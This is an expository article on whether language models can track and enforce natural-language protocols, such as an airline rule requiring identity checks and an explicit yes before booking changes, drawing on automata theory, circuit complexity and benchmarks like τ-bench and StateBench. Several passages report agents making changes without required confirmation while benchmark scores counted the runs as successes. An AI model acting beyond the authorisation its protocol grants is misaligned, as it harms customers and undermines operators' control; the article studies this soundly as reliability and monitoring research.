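# Can language models reliably enforce multi-step protocols written in natural language?

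## What it means to enforce a protocol

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Companies now use these models as agents that read a customer's message and then either write a reply or issue a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something, such as look up an order or cancel a flight. Many of these actions are allowed only after something else has happened. For example, an airline may want its agent to change a booking only after checking the customer's identity and getting an explicit yes. A protocol is a set of such rules, in which the actions allowed now depend on what happened earlier. According to *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), in almost every agent framework in use, such a rule is a sentence in the model's instructions, and the developer trusts the model to follow it. Anyone who lets an agent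 handle money or bookings needs to know how far that trust is justified and when ordinary software outside the model should enforce the rule instead.

Many companies use AI agents to handle customer requests. Delta's *More control, fewer taps* describes an AI assistant in the airline's app that rebooks passengers during disruptions, cancels whole itineraries, and requests the refund or issues a credit within the chat. Delta had opened it to every member of its loyalty programme by August 2026, according to *Delta rolls out AI-powered Concierge to all SkyMiles Members* (Falconer, 2026). The US insurer Guardian Life is giving agents from the startup Sierra about a million calls a year to check dental benefits, along with payments and questions about claims, according to *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Mistakes in this work can be hard to reverse.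 *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation.

### What the model has to go on

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers and produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a conversation, a transformer can use what it learned in training and its context, which consists of the developer's instructions, the messages so far, and any tool calls and their results. It may also write a chain of thought, intermediate text that it produces before the answer and can read back.

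*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) builds its agents this way. In this widely used benchmark, agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The instructions contain the company's policy, and at each turn the model produces either a message or a tool call. The design keeps no separate record of where the conversation stands. *SKILL.state* (2026) identifies this as the weak point of long procedures, because the model must reconstruct the state from the accumulated text to execute them correctly.

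### One protocol, written as an automaton

A finite automaton has a finite number of states and moves between them as it reads events. It suits protocols well because its state can record only the part of the history that determines which actions are allowed now (the protocol state). Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, define a finite automaton as a set of states, a set of inputs, a starting state, and a transition function that gives the next state for every pair of state and input.

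Four states and four events are enough for the booking rule. The events are v (the identity check passes), y (the customer says an explicit yes), m (the customer sends any other message), and w (the agent makes a change). The conversation starts in state U, and each cell of the table gives the next state.

| State | Meaning | v | y | m | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | identity unchecked | V | U | U | X |
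| V | checked, no current confirmation | V | C | V | X |
| C | checked and confirmed | C | C | V | V |
| X | violation, permanent | X | X | X | X |

The agent's own messages and look-ups do not appear, since they make no difference to what the agent may do. In a prompt, the same protocol takes two sentences:

> Make no change to a booking until the customer has passed the identity check and has then given an explicit yes. Each yes covers one change, and it lapses if the customer sends any other message first.

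The policies in τ-bench contain much the same rule in looser words. Before changing the database, the airline agent must "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed". The policy doesn't specify whether one yes can cover two changes. Sikaroudi turned this airline policy into an automaton with two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". Only customer messages can move it between states, so a single yes covers every change the agent makes before the customer writes again. The table above is stricter. Either choice is defensible, but drawing the automaton forces a choice that someone writing a prompt can overlook.

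The table is also a simplification, because state C does not record which change the customer agreed to. An agent could cancel a flight after the customer agreed only to an extra bag, without violating the table's rules. Preventing this requires a separate confirmed state for each change the agent might propose.

A trace is the ordered record of events in one run. In the trace v, y, w, m, w, the customer first gives an email address that matches an account (v, from U to V). The agent describes a new flight and the customer answers "yes" (y, to C). The agent rebooks the flight, which uses up the confirmation (w, back to V). The customer then writes, "Thanks, can I bring a second suitcase?" (m, still V). The agent adds the suitcase and its fee without asking for confirmation (w, to X). This fifth event breaks the protocol, even though the customer asked for the suitcase and may be happy with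 the result.

In *Temporal Logics for Representing Agent Communication Protocols*, Endriss defines a dialogue as legal if and only if the protocol's automaton accepts it. Here the automaton accepts every trace, finished or not, that has stayed out of X. Endriss also writes such protocols as formulas of linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Endriss calls a protocol shallow if the previous move alone determines whether the next one is legal. The booking protocol is not shallow, because the change w is legal in the trace v, y, w but a violation in y, w, even though y comes just before it in both. Permission for the change depends on the identity check, even if the check happened a hundred messages earlier. The gap is the number of steps between such an event and the later action that depends on it.

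### Obeying the rule and finishing the task

Conformance is the degree to which a trace obeys the protocol, whether or not the task succeeds. An agent can easily achieve one without the other, but the usual way of scoring agents measures only task success. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could issue a return without the customer's confirmation and still receive full marks.

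Agents often violate the protocol in benchmark runs that are scored as successes, so a high success rate is weak evidence that an agent followed it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 and found that 27% to 78% of the reported successes concealed a violation. Those violations include misquoted policies, invented data and unanswered customer questions, and the judge was itself a language model (GPT-5), so the figure does not estimate how often agents skipped confirmations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looks more narrowly at whether agents followed required procedure on a successor to τ-bench. Of 58 perfect-score traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, 48 contained at least one procedural violation.

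### Four abilities that a breach can hide

Adding the suitcase without a yes could have had any of four causes.

The agent may have misread the rule. If it thinks one yes permits any change for the rest of the conversation, it will add the suitcase even if it remembers everything that happened. Or the agent may understand the rule but fail at state tracking, which means working out the current state from the sequence of events so far. It would then treat the yes as still valid because it lost track of the fact that the new flight had used it up.

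Acting on the state is a separate ability from knowing it. A model could correctly answer, if asked, that it has no current confirmation, but still make the change because the customer sounds impatient. Sikaroudi's simulated customers, who were told to push back when first asked for a yes, got prompted agents to skip the confirmation, but we can't tell from that alone whether the agents knew they lacked it.

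Finally, the automaton takes y and m as given, so a labelling function has to turn raw messages and tool calls into these true-or-false events. Sikaroudi's software counted a message as a yes if it contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah", a test that would accept "yes, but not that one". An earlier version also accepted "go ahead". Two reasonable labelling functions can disagree about whether the same conversation contains a breach.

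Experiments differ in which of these abilities they exercise. Samiei and colleagues gave models an automaton in the prompt, with nouns such as "cat" for states and adjectives such as "red" for inputs, and asked only for the resulting state. This mainly tests reading the rules and tracking the state, because the inputs are trivial to recognise and no customer is pressuring the model. To separate those two abilities, they compared two automata with 80 transitions each. After 50 steps, Gemini-2.5-flash was still fully accurate on the automaton with 40 states and 2 possible inputs, but its accuracy had fallen to about 50% on the one with 2 states and 40 inputs. The researchers suggest that the model struggled to find the one applicable rule among forty similar lines. That remains a hypothesis, but poor memory for the state is an unlikely cause when there are only two states.

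A τ-bench conversation, by contrast, requires all four abilities at once, so a developer cannot tell from a bad score which one to repair. A model that scores well on an automaton puzzle will not necessarily do well in a conversation with an irritable customer.

### Following, detecting, preventing

An agent follows the protocol when its own choices keep the trace out of X. Detecting a breach means comparing the trace with the protocol and reporting that the fifth event was illegal. An auditor can do that a week later, after the customer has paid for the suitcase. Preventing the breach requires a check after the model issues the tool call and before the software executes it.

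Endriss treats detecting violations during the run as the minimum, since a protocol is of little use if nobody can tell when it is broken, and sets aside the question of how to react. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, similarly divide enforcement into stating the rule formally, checking whether an agent's sequence of actions satisfies it, and intervening when it does not. Intervention can leave a customer unserved, because after a blocked call the agent still has to ask for the customer's confirmation. An agent that never changes anything also conforms perfectly, even though it does nothing for the customer. Dantas and colleagues therefore measure a "safe success rate", the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly while also satisfying the rule.

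In native enforcement, the model follows the protocol by itself, using rules in its prompt or learned in training. The alternative is an external monitor, ordinary software outside the model that computes the protocol state and reports or blocks violations. For the booking protocol, the monitor needs little more than the table above and a variable that stores the current state. If the model requests a change while in state C, the monitor allows the call and moves to V. In U or V, it blocks the call. Because the change never takes place, the conversation stays in the same state and never reaches X.

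Software can then track the state and act on it exactly, by looking up each step in the table. The person who writes the table reads the rule once and can test the result before any customer uses it. Recognising events is still difficult when they come from free text, as the customer's yes does. The identity check is easy to recognise because a tool returns a definite result.

Working systems often mix the two arrangements. The shop software in τ-bench rejects any request from the model to exchange an order that has not arrived yet. The airline software does not check whether the fare rules permit a flight change, and the policy makes the agent responsible for checking.

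### Reliability of one step and of a whole run

Turn accuracy and task accuracy are easy to confuse. Turn accuracy is the share of steps that are correct given the state the model had inferred before each step. Task accuracy is the share of runs in which every step so far is correct. Suppose a model has to name the state after each event of the trace v, y, w, m, w. The correct answers are V, C, V, V, X. A model that doesn't apply the rule that a change uses up the confirmation might answer V, C, C, V, X. Its third answer is wrong, but the fourth is correct because m leads from C to V, and the fifth is also correct. Turn accuracy is four out of five, but the run counts as a failure for task accuracy from the third event on.

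*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) relates a model's accuracy per step to the number of steps it can complete without error. In the simplest case, every step succeeds independently with the same probability p, and the model never recovers from an error. A run of n steps is then entirely correct with probability pⁿ, and the success rate falls to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, rounded up.

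| Accuracy per step | Right throughout 50 steps | Right throughout 196 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 14% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 82% | 693 |
| 0.9998 | 99% | 96% | 3,466 |

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step gets through 196 steps without error in only about 14% of runs. To reach 99% over 50 steps, it needs an accuracy of about 0.9998 per step, or one error in 5,000. Sinha and colleagues stress that, by the same arithmetic, once accuracy is high, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent complete runs about ten times as long with the same reliability. Still, 99% per run is a modest standard at the scale of Guardian's contract, where it would mean 10,000 faulty calls in a million.

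Real runs do not satisfy the assumptions exactly. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step falls as a run goes on, and that models sometimes correct their mistakes. Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes repeated success more common than a constant success rate would predict. Yao and colleagues report pass^k, the chance that all of k separate attempts at the same task succeed. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks on average, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o evidently solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, so the average describes neither group well.

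The assumption of no recovery fits some protocol errors better than others. A model that wrongly takes the conversation to be in C can still correct the mistake before it acts, and in the example above the customer's next message corrected it automatically. But if the model makes a change without a valid yes, it has breached the protocol, and a later apology doesn't undo that. The n in the formula also depends on which errors are counted. A conversation of fifty messages with two changes gives the model fifty chances to lose track of the state but only two to break the rule.

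## Which protocols a transformer can track in a single pass

Theorists understand state tracking better than the other abilities that enforcement requires, because they can pose it as an exact mathematical problem. They assume that a model has read the rules correctly and recognises every event, then ask whether a transformer can work out the current state in a single pass, meaning one trip through its layers without writing any intermediate text. For some protocols, it almost certainly cannot. The booking rule belongs to a much easier class than those protocols, so this result does not rule out language models enforcing it.

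### Events as functions

Each event in the booking protocol is a function that takes any state and returns the next one. For example, the event m (any other message) sends C to V and leaves the other three states unchanged. We can find the state after a whole trace by applying the functions in order, starting from U.

We can also combine the functions before we know the starting state. The table shows this for the trace v, y, w, m, w, in which the agent added a suitcase without a fresh yes.

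| Stretch of the trace | From U | From V | From C | From X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v, y | C | C | C | X |
| w, m | X | X | V | X |
| v, y, w, m | V | V | V | X |
| v, y, w, m, w | X | X | X | X |

Two people could fill in the first two rows independently and at the same time. Feeding the first row's results into the second then gives the third row. State tracking therefore doesn't have to go one event at a time, which is important for transformers.

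The functions that a protocol's events can produce, together with the function that changes nothing, form a finite monoid, which is a finite set with a rule for combining any two members into another member, where grouping doesn't affect the result. The word problem for a monoid is to find the single member that a sequence of members combines into. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of a light switch with two events, "flip" and "do nothing". Its word problem is parity, the task of working out whether the number of flips is odd or even.

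### Why a fixed number of layers matters

A recurrent neural network reads one event at a time and updates a stored state after each, so a trace of 1,000 events takes 1,000 successive updates. A transformer processes all positions in parallel in each layer, where a mechanism called attention lets every position gather information from earlier ones. Within a single pass, only the layers run one after another, and their number is the same whether the trace has ten events or ten thousand.

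Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many steps have to happen in sequence. Three classes of problems matter here, all defined by circuits whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input.

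- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, each of which may take any number of inputs.
- TC0 adds threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. This makes counting easy.
- NC1 allows only two inputs per gate but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

TC0 contains AC0, and NC1 contains TC0. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because no AC0 circuit family can solve parity. Most complexity theorists believe TC0 is also strictly smaller than NC1, but this is unproven.

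Merrill and Sabharwal showed in earlier work that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Their proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Attention mostly computes weighted sums, and threshold gates can add many numbers in constant depth.

### Five people who swap roles

Suppose five employees each hold a different role, any two of them may swap roles at any time, and only the current approver may authorise a refund. The record contains only lines such as "Dana and Lee swap". To check whether a refund is allowed, a model has to work out who the approver is now.

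Merrill and colleagues describe the same problem with five balls. Answering it for every possible sequence of swaps requires solving the word problem for S5, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. They also prove that following a chess game is equally hard if the record gives only each move's starting and ending squares.

The difficulty comes from a theorem David Barrington proved in 1986. Take two rearrangements, a and b. Do a, then b, then undo a, then undo b. If we replace either one with "do nothing", all the objects return to their places. If both are present, some objects end up somewhere new, so the sequence works like an AND gate. With five objects, we can choose a and b so that the result is a rearrangement of the same type, which we can use in another such sequence, and so on to any depth. A long enough list of swaps among five people can therefore encode any problem in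 NC1. With four objects or fewer, repeated nesting eventually always gives "do nothing".

A transformer that could identify the approver in one pass, for traces of every length, would put all of NC1 inside TC0, so no such transformer exists if the conjecture is true. Merrill and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to Mamba and related state-space models. These models process text recurrently, and some researchers had expected them to track state better than transformers. In the experiments, neither they nor transformers learned to compose permutations with a fixed number of layers, while a simple recurrent network learned to do so with one layer.

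### Shortcuts

For many other protocols, a transformer does not need one layer per event. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash et al., 2022) defines a shortcut as a network that reproduces an automaton's states on a trace of length T with a depth that grows more slowly than T.

Their most general construction extends the table above. One layer combines neighbouring events into functions that cover two events each, the next combines those into functions that cover four, and so on. Ten layers cover about 1,000 events and sixteen cover about 65,000. This works for every finite automaton, including the five-employee example, and the network's width depends only on the number of states. The depth still grows slowly with the length of the trace, so the construction does not contradict the S5 result.

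Some automata need only a constant number of layers. To show this, Liu and colleagues use a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which breaks every finite automaton into simple components, loosely as a whole number breaks into primes. Two kinds of component are easy for a transformer, memory cells that new events overwrite and counters that wrap around like a clock. For parity, a single layer can count the flips by attending equally to all earlier positions, then take the remainder after dividing by two. Mathematicians call an automaton soluble (or solvable) if it consists only of such components, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers can track it at every length. The remaining components are groups of permutations that do not break down any further, such as the 60 even permutations of five objects. Liu and colleagues proved that automata containing them have no constant-depth shortcut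 of reasonable width, unless TC0 equals NC1.

The guarantee for soluble automata is expensive, because the width of the network in the general construction grows exponentially with the number of states. Particular protocols often have much cheaper shortcuts. The booking protocol needs only three rounds of attention:

1. Each event checks whether the identity check (v) came before it.
2. Each event finds the latest earlier yes, other message or change. The customer's confirmation is current only if that event was a yes that came after the identity check.
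3. Each event checks whether any change so far took place without a current confirmation. If so, the state is X.

In the suitcase example, the latest such event before the final change is a question, not a yes, so the change is a violation. The procedure is the same whether the identity check happened five events earlier or five thousand. Importantly, it assumes that attention can pick out the latest event of a certain type from a long list.

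### Four levels of protocol

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems into four nested levels, based on their components under the Krohn–Rhodes theorem. Its examples come from programming, but rules from ordinary protocols fit the same levels.

| Level | Typical update in a program | Example of a protocol rule | Components | Matching logic |
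|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | set x once and never change it | identity checked once | switches that stay on | a restricted past fragment of LTL |
| aperiodic | overwrite x with a new value | a yes that lapses | memory cells | full LTL |
| soluble | add 5 to x | every third change goes to audit | memory cells and wrap-around counters | first-order logic with modular counting |
| general | swap x and y | five people freely exchange roles | any | monadic second-order logic |

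The rule that identity must be checked once before any change needs three states: unchecked, checked and violated. From unchecked, the identity check leads to checked, and a premature change leads to violated. The rule is r-trivial because the protocol never returns to a state it has left. "No more than three changes per conversation" is also r-trivial, since the count only goes up and then stops.

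The booking protocol's confirmation can reset, so the state can move from V to C and back any number of times. The protocol is therefore not r-trivial, but it is aperiodic, which means that repeating any sequence of events eventually stops changing the state. This would fail only if some sequence swapped V and C, because repeating it would make the state alternate forever. No sequence does this, because a yes sends both states to C, any other message sends both to V, a change sends V to the permanent violation state, and the identity check leaves both unchanged.

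**Every third change goes to audit.** The agent has to track the remainder when the number of changes so far is divided by three. Each new change alters that remainder, however many came before it, so the rule is not aperiodic. It needs a wrap-around counter, which makes it soluble. If we add this rule to the booking protocol, the combined protocol is soluble too, because its hardest component determines its level.

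A protocol in which five employees swap roles needs the general level, because the swaps generate all of S5, which is not a soluble group, as it would be with four employees. An automaton that tracks only who the approver is needs five states, one more than the booking protocol, so the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty.

How software records events can also change the level. If each entry reads "Dana is now approver and Lee is now auditor", a model only has to find the latest entry for each person, and the problem becomes aperiodic. Merrill and colleagues similarly note that standard chess notation, which names the piece that moves, may make a game easier to follow. A developer who controls the format of tool results can therefore make tracking easier without changing the protocol.

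Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express exactly the protocols at the aperiodic level, so tracking a protocol that can be written as an LTL formula never requires counting in cycles or composing permutations. The r-trivial level matches only a fragment of LTL, which can express that something happened earlier but not that nothing has cancelled it since. That fragment is enough for the identity check, but a confirmation that lapses requires the "since" operator.

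### Which levels a transformer can express

The four levels also correspond to circuit classes. AC0 contains all aperiodic problems, and NC1 contains all four levels. If TC0 and NC1 differ, as conjectured, then TC0 contains exactly the levels up to soluble. Transformers can solve only problems in TC0, so under this conjecture soluble is the highest level they could reach.

Whether they reach it depends on how theorists model attention. Real transformers use softmax attention, which averages over all earlier positions, giving each some weight. A common idealisation, averaging hard attention, gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that these idealised transformers can track all soluble protocols and no others, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ and that precision grows logarithmically with trace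 length. These transformers can carry out the three-round procedure for the booking protocol.

Softmax attention with limited precision is weaker. If every number in the network has a fixed number of bits, softmax transformers can track only r-trivial protocols, according to results the paper cites, although some ways of rounding sums let them track certain aperiodic protocols that are not r-trivial. If the sums inside attention, and nothing else, have higher precision, they can track more than r-trivial protocols but still not every aperiodic one. Theorists think this last model best describes which problems transformers can learn on short inputs and then solve on longer ones.

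Under this last model, a transformer can't track the booking protocol at every conversation length. Once the identity check has passed, the customer's messages set and reset the confirmation like a single memory cell, while look-ups leave it unchanged. All aperiodic protocols are built from such cells, and the paper shows that a network can track a combination of components by stacking the layers that track each one. If a transformer could track one cell at every length, it could therefore track every aperiodic protocol, which the model rules out. Intuitively, if the scores in softmax attention have an upper limit, the latest message's share of the weight shrinks as the conversation grows, until the transformer can't tell it apart from older messages.

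So a fairly realistic theory predicts that no single transformer can track the booking rule perfectly in conversations of unlimited length, even though the rule is far easier than S5. The theory doesn't predict the length at which errors begin, so we need experiments to find it.

### What training finds

Training may fail to find a suitable network even when a proof shows that one exists. Liu and colleagues tested this by training small transformers, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 different automata. The models saw random sequences of 100 inputs and had to name the state after each input. For every automaton, including the one for S5, the best model reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length. There are too many possible sequences for the models to have memorised them. However, training was unstable, so these results come from the best of 20 models trained for each setting.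 Harder automata also needed deeper networks, as the theory predicts.

The solutions often failed on inputs unlike those in training. Accuracy dropped sharply on longer sequences. It also dropped on parity when the proportion of ones moved away from the 50% seen in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to count the ones and look up whether the total was odd or even, which fails for totals that were rare in training. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed perfectly accurate in both cases.

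These failures matter for protocols because a model might learn to handle confirmations from conversations with one or two changes and then face a customer who makes fifteen. If it has learned a rule that matches the protocol's state only in short conversations, a high score on short tests would not reveal the problem.

#### How StateBench works

StateBench, the benchmark that accompanies the four-level hierarchy, tests much longer sequences. In each problem, the model receives starting values for 2 to 16 variables and a list of 8 to 64,000 updates, and must give the final values. The researchers first generate a problem at the general level, in which some updates set a variable to a new value and others swap two variables, and then derive the easier versions from it. For the soluble version, they replace the swaps with additions that wrap around at a maximum value. For the aperiodic version,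 they write out the value that a swap would have copied, and for the r-trivial version, they repeat each variable's starting value throughout. The four versions therefore have the same number of variables and updates, so differences in accuracy come mainly from the type of update.

The researchers also measured the share of steps at which a different value could change the final result. The median was 8% for the r-trivial and aperiodic problems, 76% for the soluble ones and 75% for the general ones. This helps explain why counting rules are harder than the booking rule. If an agent overlooks one of the customer's messages under the booking rule, the next message usually corrects its record of the confirmation. But if it overlooks one change under the audit rule, its count stays wrong for the rest of the conversation.

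#### Models trained on the task

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates, then tested them on up to 64,000. They compared transformers with Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design that stores its memory in a matrix S. At each token t, the network computes a key k, which determines where in the matrix to write, and a value v, which is what it writes there:

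> S(t) = α (I − β k kᵀ) S(t−1) + β k vᵀ

α controls how much of the old memory survives, and β controls how strongly the new value replaces the old one. With β = 1 and α = 1, the network overwrites the value stored under that key and keeps the rest, as a lapsing confirmation requires. If β can go up to 2, the network can also reverse the sign of a stored value, which lets it track whether a count is odd or even. This version can express every finite automaton. The version with β limited to 1 can express every aperiodic protocol and, with the help of rounding errors, at least some protocols that involve counting.

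| Level | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial, aperiodic, soluble | learned the training lengths but failed on much longer sequences | accurate up to 64,000 updates |
| general | did not fully learn even the training lengths | learned the training lengths; with β up to 2, stayed accurate to about ten times those lengths |

The length at which the transformers failed depended on how they represented position. Those without explicit position encoding began to fail just beyond the training lengths. Those with rotary encoding, which most current language models use, kept working up to about ten times the training length, or roughly 2,500 updates. Few customer conversations contain that many events.

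The transformers' failure on the general level seems to conflict with the results of Liu and colleagues, whose models learned S5 at length 100. One likely reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues gave their models the correct state after every input during training, while StateBench provides only the final values. When they hid most of the intermediate states, their transformers also had trouble learning S5. Companies that train agents on conversations labeled only as successes or failures give them even less information about the state.

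#### Models trained on general text

Developers rarely train a model from scratch for one protocol, so the researchers also tested models trained mainly on general text, including Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, and a variant that mixes attention with Gated DeltaNet. Each model had to choose among five answers, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. The models did well on r-trivial problems but reached only about 90% on aperiodic ones, and their accuracy fell as the sequences grew. On general problems, they did no better than guessing at any length.

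Those figures are best-case scores, because the researchers presented every problem in six formats and reported each model's score on its best one. Models did much better when the updates appeared as "magic numbers" scattered through an essay, a format common in other benchmarks, than when the same updates appeared as instructions for a spreadsheet. The underlying automaton was identical, so the difference comes from how hard the updates are to read, not how hard the state is to track. The four levels therefore leave out some of what makes a protocol hard for a model, as results on the automaton puzzles of Samiei and colleagues also suggested.

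Finally, the researchers tested four proprietary models from September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These had to produce the final values themselves. All four did well on the r-trivial and aperiodic problems. On the soluble and general ones, their accuracy fell as the input grew and was close to zero by somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, or about 500 to 3,000 updates at very roughly 20 tokens per update.

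These are the most encouraging results for the booking rule, because they put current models on the right side of the line between aperiodic and soluble. They are less informative about single-pass tracking, because StateBench does not report whether the four models could write out intermediate steps before answering. StateBench also has only 2,720 samples per condition. Even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of about one in 900, well above the one in 5,000 required in the earlier 50-step example.

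### Does the S5 result rule out native enforcement?

According to one argument, transformers cannot enforce protocols because they can solve only problems in TC0, state tracking lies outside TC0, and enforcing a protocol requires tracking its state. This argument relies on four premises, some much better supported than others.

**The theorems assume the model writes nothing down**, since they cover only a single pass. An agent that writes a chain of thought makes another pass for every token, so the number of successive steps is no longer fixed. Most agents can do this, so this premise is the easiest to avoid in practice.

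**The S5 result assumes that the trace can be of any length.** It rules out a fixed network that is right on every sequence of every length, but a network can still be right on all sequences of up to 1,000 events. The pairing construction provides one, and its depth grows only with the logarithm of the maximum length. A customer conversation has perhaps fifty messages, but agents that work for days on a software project produce far longer traces, so the assumption is more realistic for them. Even for these agents, the theorem guarantees only that the model will get some sequence wrong. It doesn't predict how often errors occur on typical sequences.

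The assumption that **TC0 and NC1 are different** still appears to be unproved. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) describes super-polynomial lower bounds for general TC0 circuits as "a central open problem" and notes that strong bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP and VNP differ, which settles an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that this proof does not provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes. The lack of a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ is still a poor reason to trust a model with a hard protocol, because few theorists expect them to be equal, and the experiments show transformers struggling with S5 either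 way.

**Real protocols are of the hard kind.** For companies' customer service protocols, this is the weakest premise. "Only after", "unless cancelled" and "at most twice" are all aperiodic or easier, as is anything else that can be written in LTL. Some rules count in cycles, such as sending every tenth claim to a human reviewer, but developers can easily give the counting to a tool. Protocols rarely allow five roles to be exchanged freely without a record of who holds which, and an auditor would probably object if one did. However, StateBench measured sensitivity in samples of real Python code and found very high values in many of them, which suggests that understanding code often does require tracking variables at the harder levels. An agent whose permissions depend on variables in a program it is running could therefore face a hard problem even if the rule is a single sentence.

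The S5 result therefore gives a developer little reason to distrust a model with the booking protocol. The stronger reasons are that softmax attention may fail to pick out the latest confirmation in a very long trace, and that training can produce a shortcut that works only on traces like those in the training data. Both problems get worse as the trace gets longer, but a model can still be highly accurate in short conversations.

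## What changes when the model writes the state down

A model that writes down the current state after every event is no longer limited to what it can compute in a single pass. To work out the next state, it needs only the last state it wrote, the new event, and the rule for that pair. In the example of the five employees, the model has written "Lee is approver", reads "Dana and Lee swap", and writes "Dana is approver". A transformer can easily compute one swap, and a trace of 1,000 swaps now gets at least 1,000 passes through the layers instead of one.

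*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can represent every finite automaton if it can write a number of intermediate steps proportional to the length of the trace. In principle, such a transformer can therefore represent all four levels of protocol, including the one with freely exchanged roles.

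### A model with a two-token context

Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, shows how to build a language model from any finite automaton, using the automaton's states and events as the vocabulary. The model sees only the last two tokens, a state followed by an event, and outputs the next state according to the transition table. The next event is then added to the text, the oldest tokens drop out of the context, and the cycle repeats.

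For the booking protocol, the vocabulary has eight tokens (U, V, C, X, v, y, m and w) and the table has sixteen entries. The text starts with U. In the following trace, the agent adds a suitcase without a fresh yes.

| New event | The two tokens in context | Token the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| v (identity check passes) | U v | V |
| y (explicit yes) | V y | C |
| w (agent changes the flight) | C w | V |
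| m (question about a suitcase) | V m | V |
| w (agent adds the suitcase) | V w | X |

By the last row, the identity check is no longer in the context, but it still has an effect because the last written state is V, not U. The model receives the same two tokens no matter how long the gap is between the check and the change.

Viriyasuthee also proves the converse, that any model with a finite context and deterministic output is a finite automaton whose states are the possible contents of its context. This hardly restricts protocols, since the booking protocol needs four states and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 128,000 has 10^640,000 possible contexts.

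Carrying only the state forward also reduces the input the model has to process. Over a trace of 1,000 events, an agent that rereads the full list at every step processes about 500,000 events, while the two-token model processes 1,000 events and 1,000 states. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that total input grows with the square of the number of steps if each call replays the full history, but only in proportion to the number of steps if each call receives just what it depends on. The paper also tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of maths problems and found that solving a whole chain in one call took less input than going step by step, but was less reliable.

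The construction assumes that the model applies the table without error and receives each event as a single unambiguous token. It also has the model write down the state before the next event arrives. Real agents often read a long stretch of conversation before reasoning about it, so for each step they have to find the right event among many.

### Whether training finds such a solution

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training by gradient descent can find a state-writing solution, even for protocols at the hardest level. The proof covers a one-layer transformer that reads a list of actions, such as "b is the opposite of a", and then writes the value of each variable in turn. The feed-forward part learns the transition table, and attention learns to fetch the last written value and the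 next action.

How far the solution extends beyond the training lengths depends on the protocol:

- In some protocols, exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as on a clock. Training on chains of one and two steps is then enough for much longer chains, up to a length that grows with the size of the vocabulary.
- If the actions are all the rearrangements of several objects, the proof guarantees only a constant multiple of the training length.

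The second case is harder because many actions have the same effect on the current state. Of the 120 ways to rearrange five roles, 24 move the approver role from Lee to Dana. A model that attends to the wrong line in the record will therefore often write the right answer, so training does little to make its attention more precise. The resulting attention is precise enough for short lists but too diffuse for long ones. Huang and colleagues show that self-training can help. In each round, the model labels chains twice as long as those it has mastered and trains on its own answers, which doubles the length it can handle.

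These theorems cover only reversible actions, so they don't apply to the booking protocol, where a customer's message leads to V from either C or V and the earlier state can't be recovered. But that protocol also has many events with the same effect. For example, a repeated identity check and an ordinary message both leave the protocol in V, so a model could plausibly learn the same imprecise habit.

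#### What the trained network contains

Zhang and colleagues looked inside trained networks to see whether they had learned a transition table or some shortcut. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on three tasks, each with 60 states: a counter that wraps around at 60, a more complicated soluble group, and the 60 even permutations of five objects, which belong to the general level. The models read the full list of events and then wrote the state after each event. They were almost perfectly accurate on all three tasks, even when a sequence had a hundred times as many events as the model had layers.

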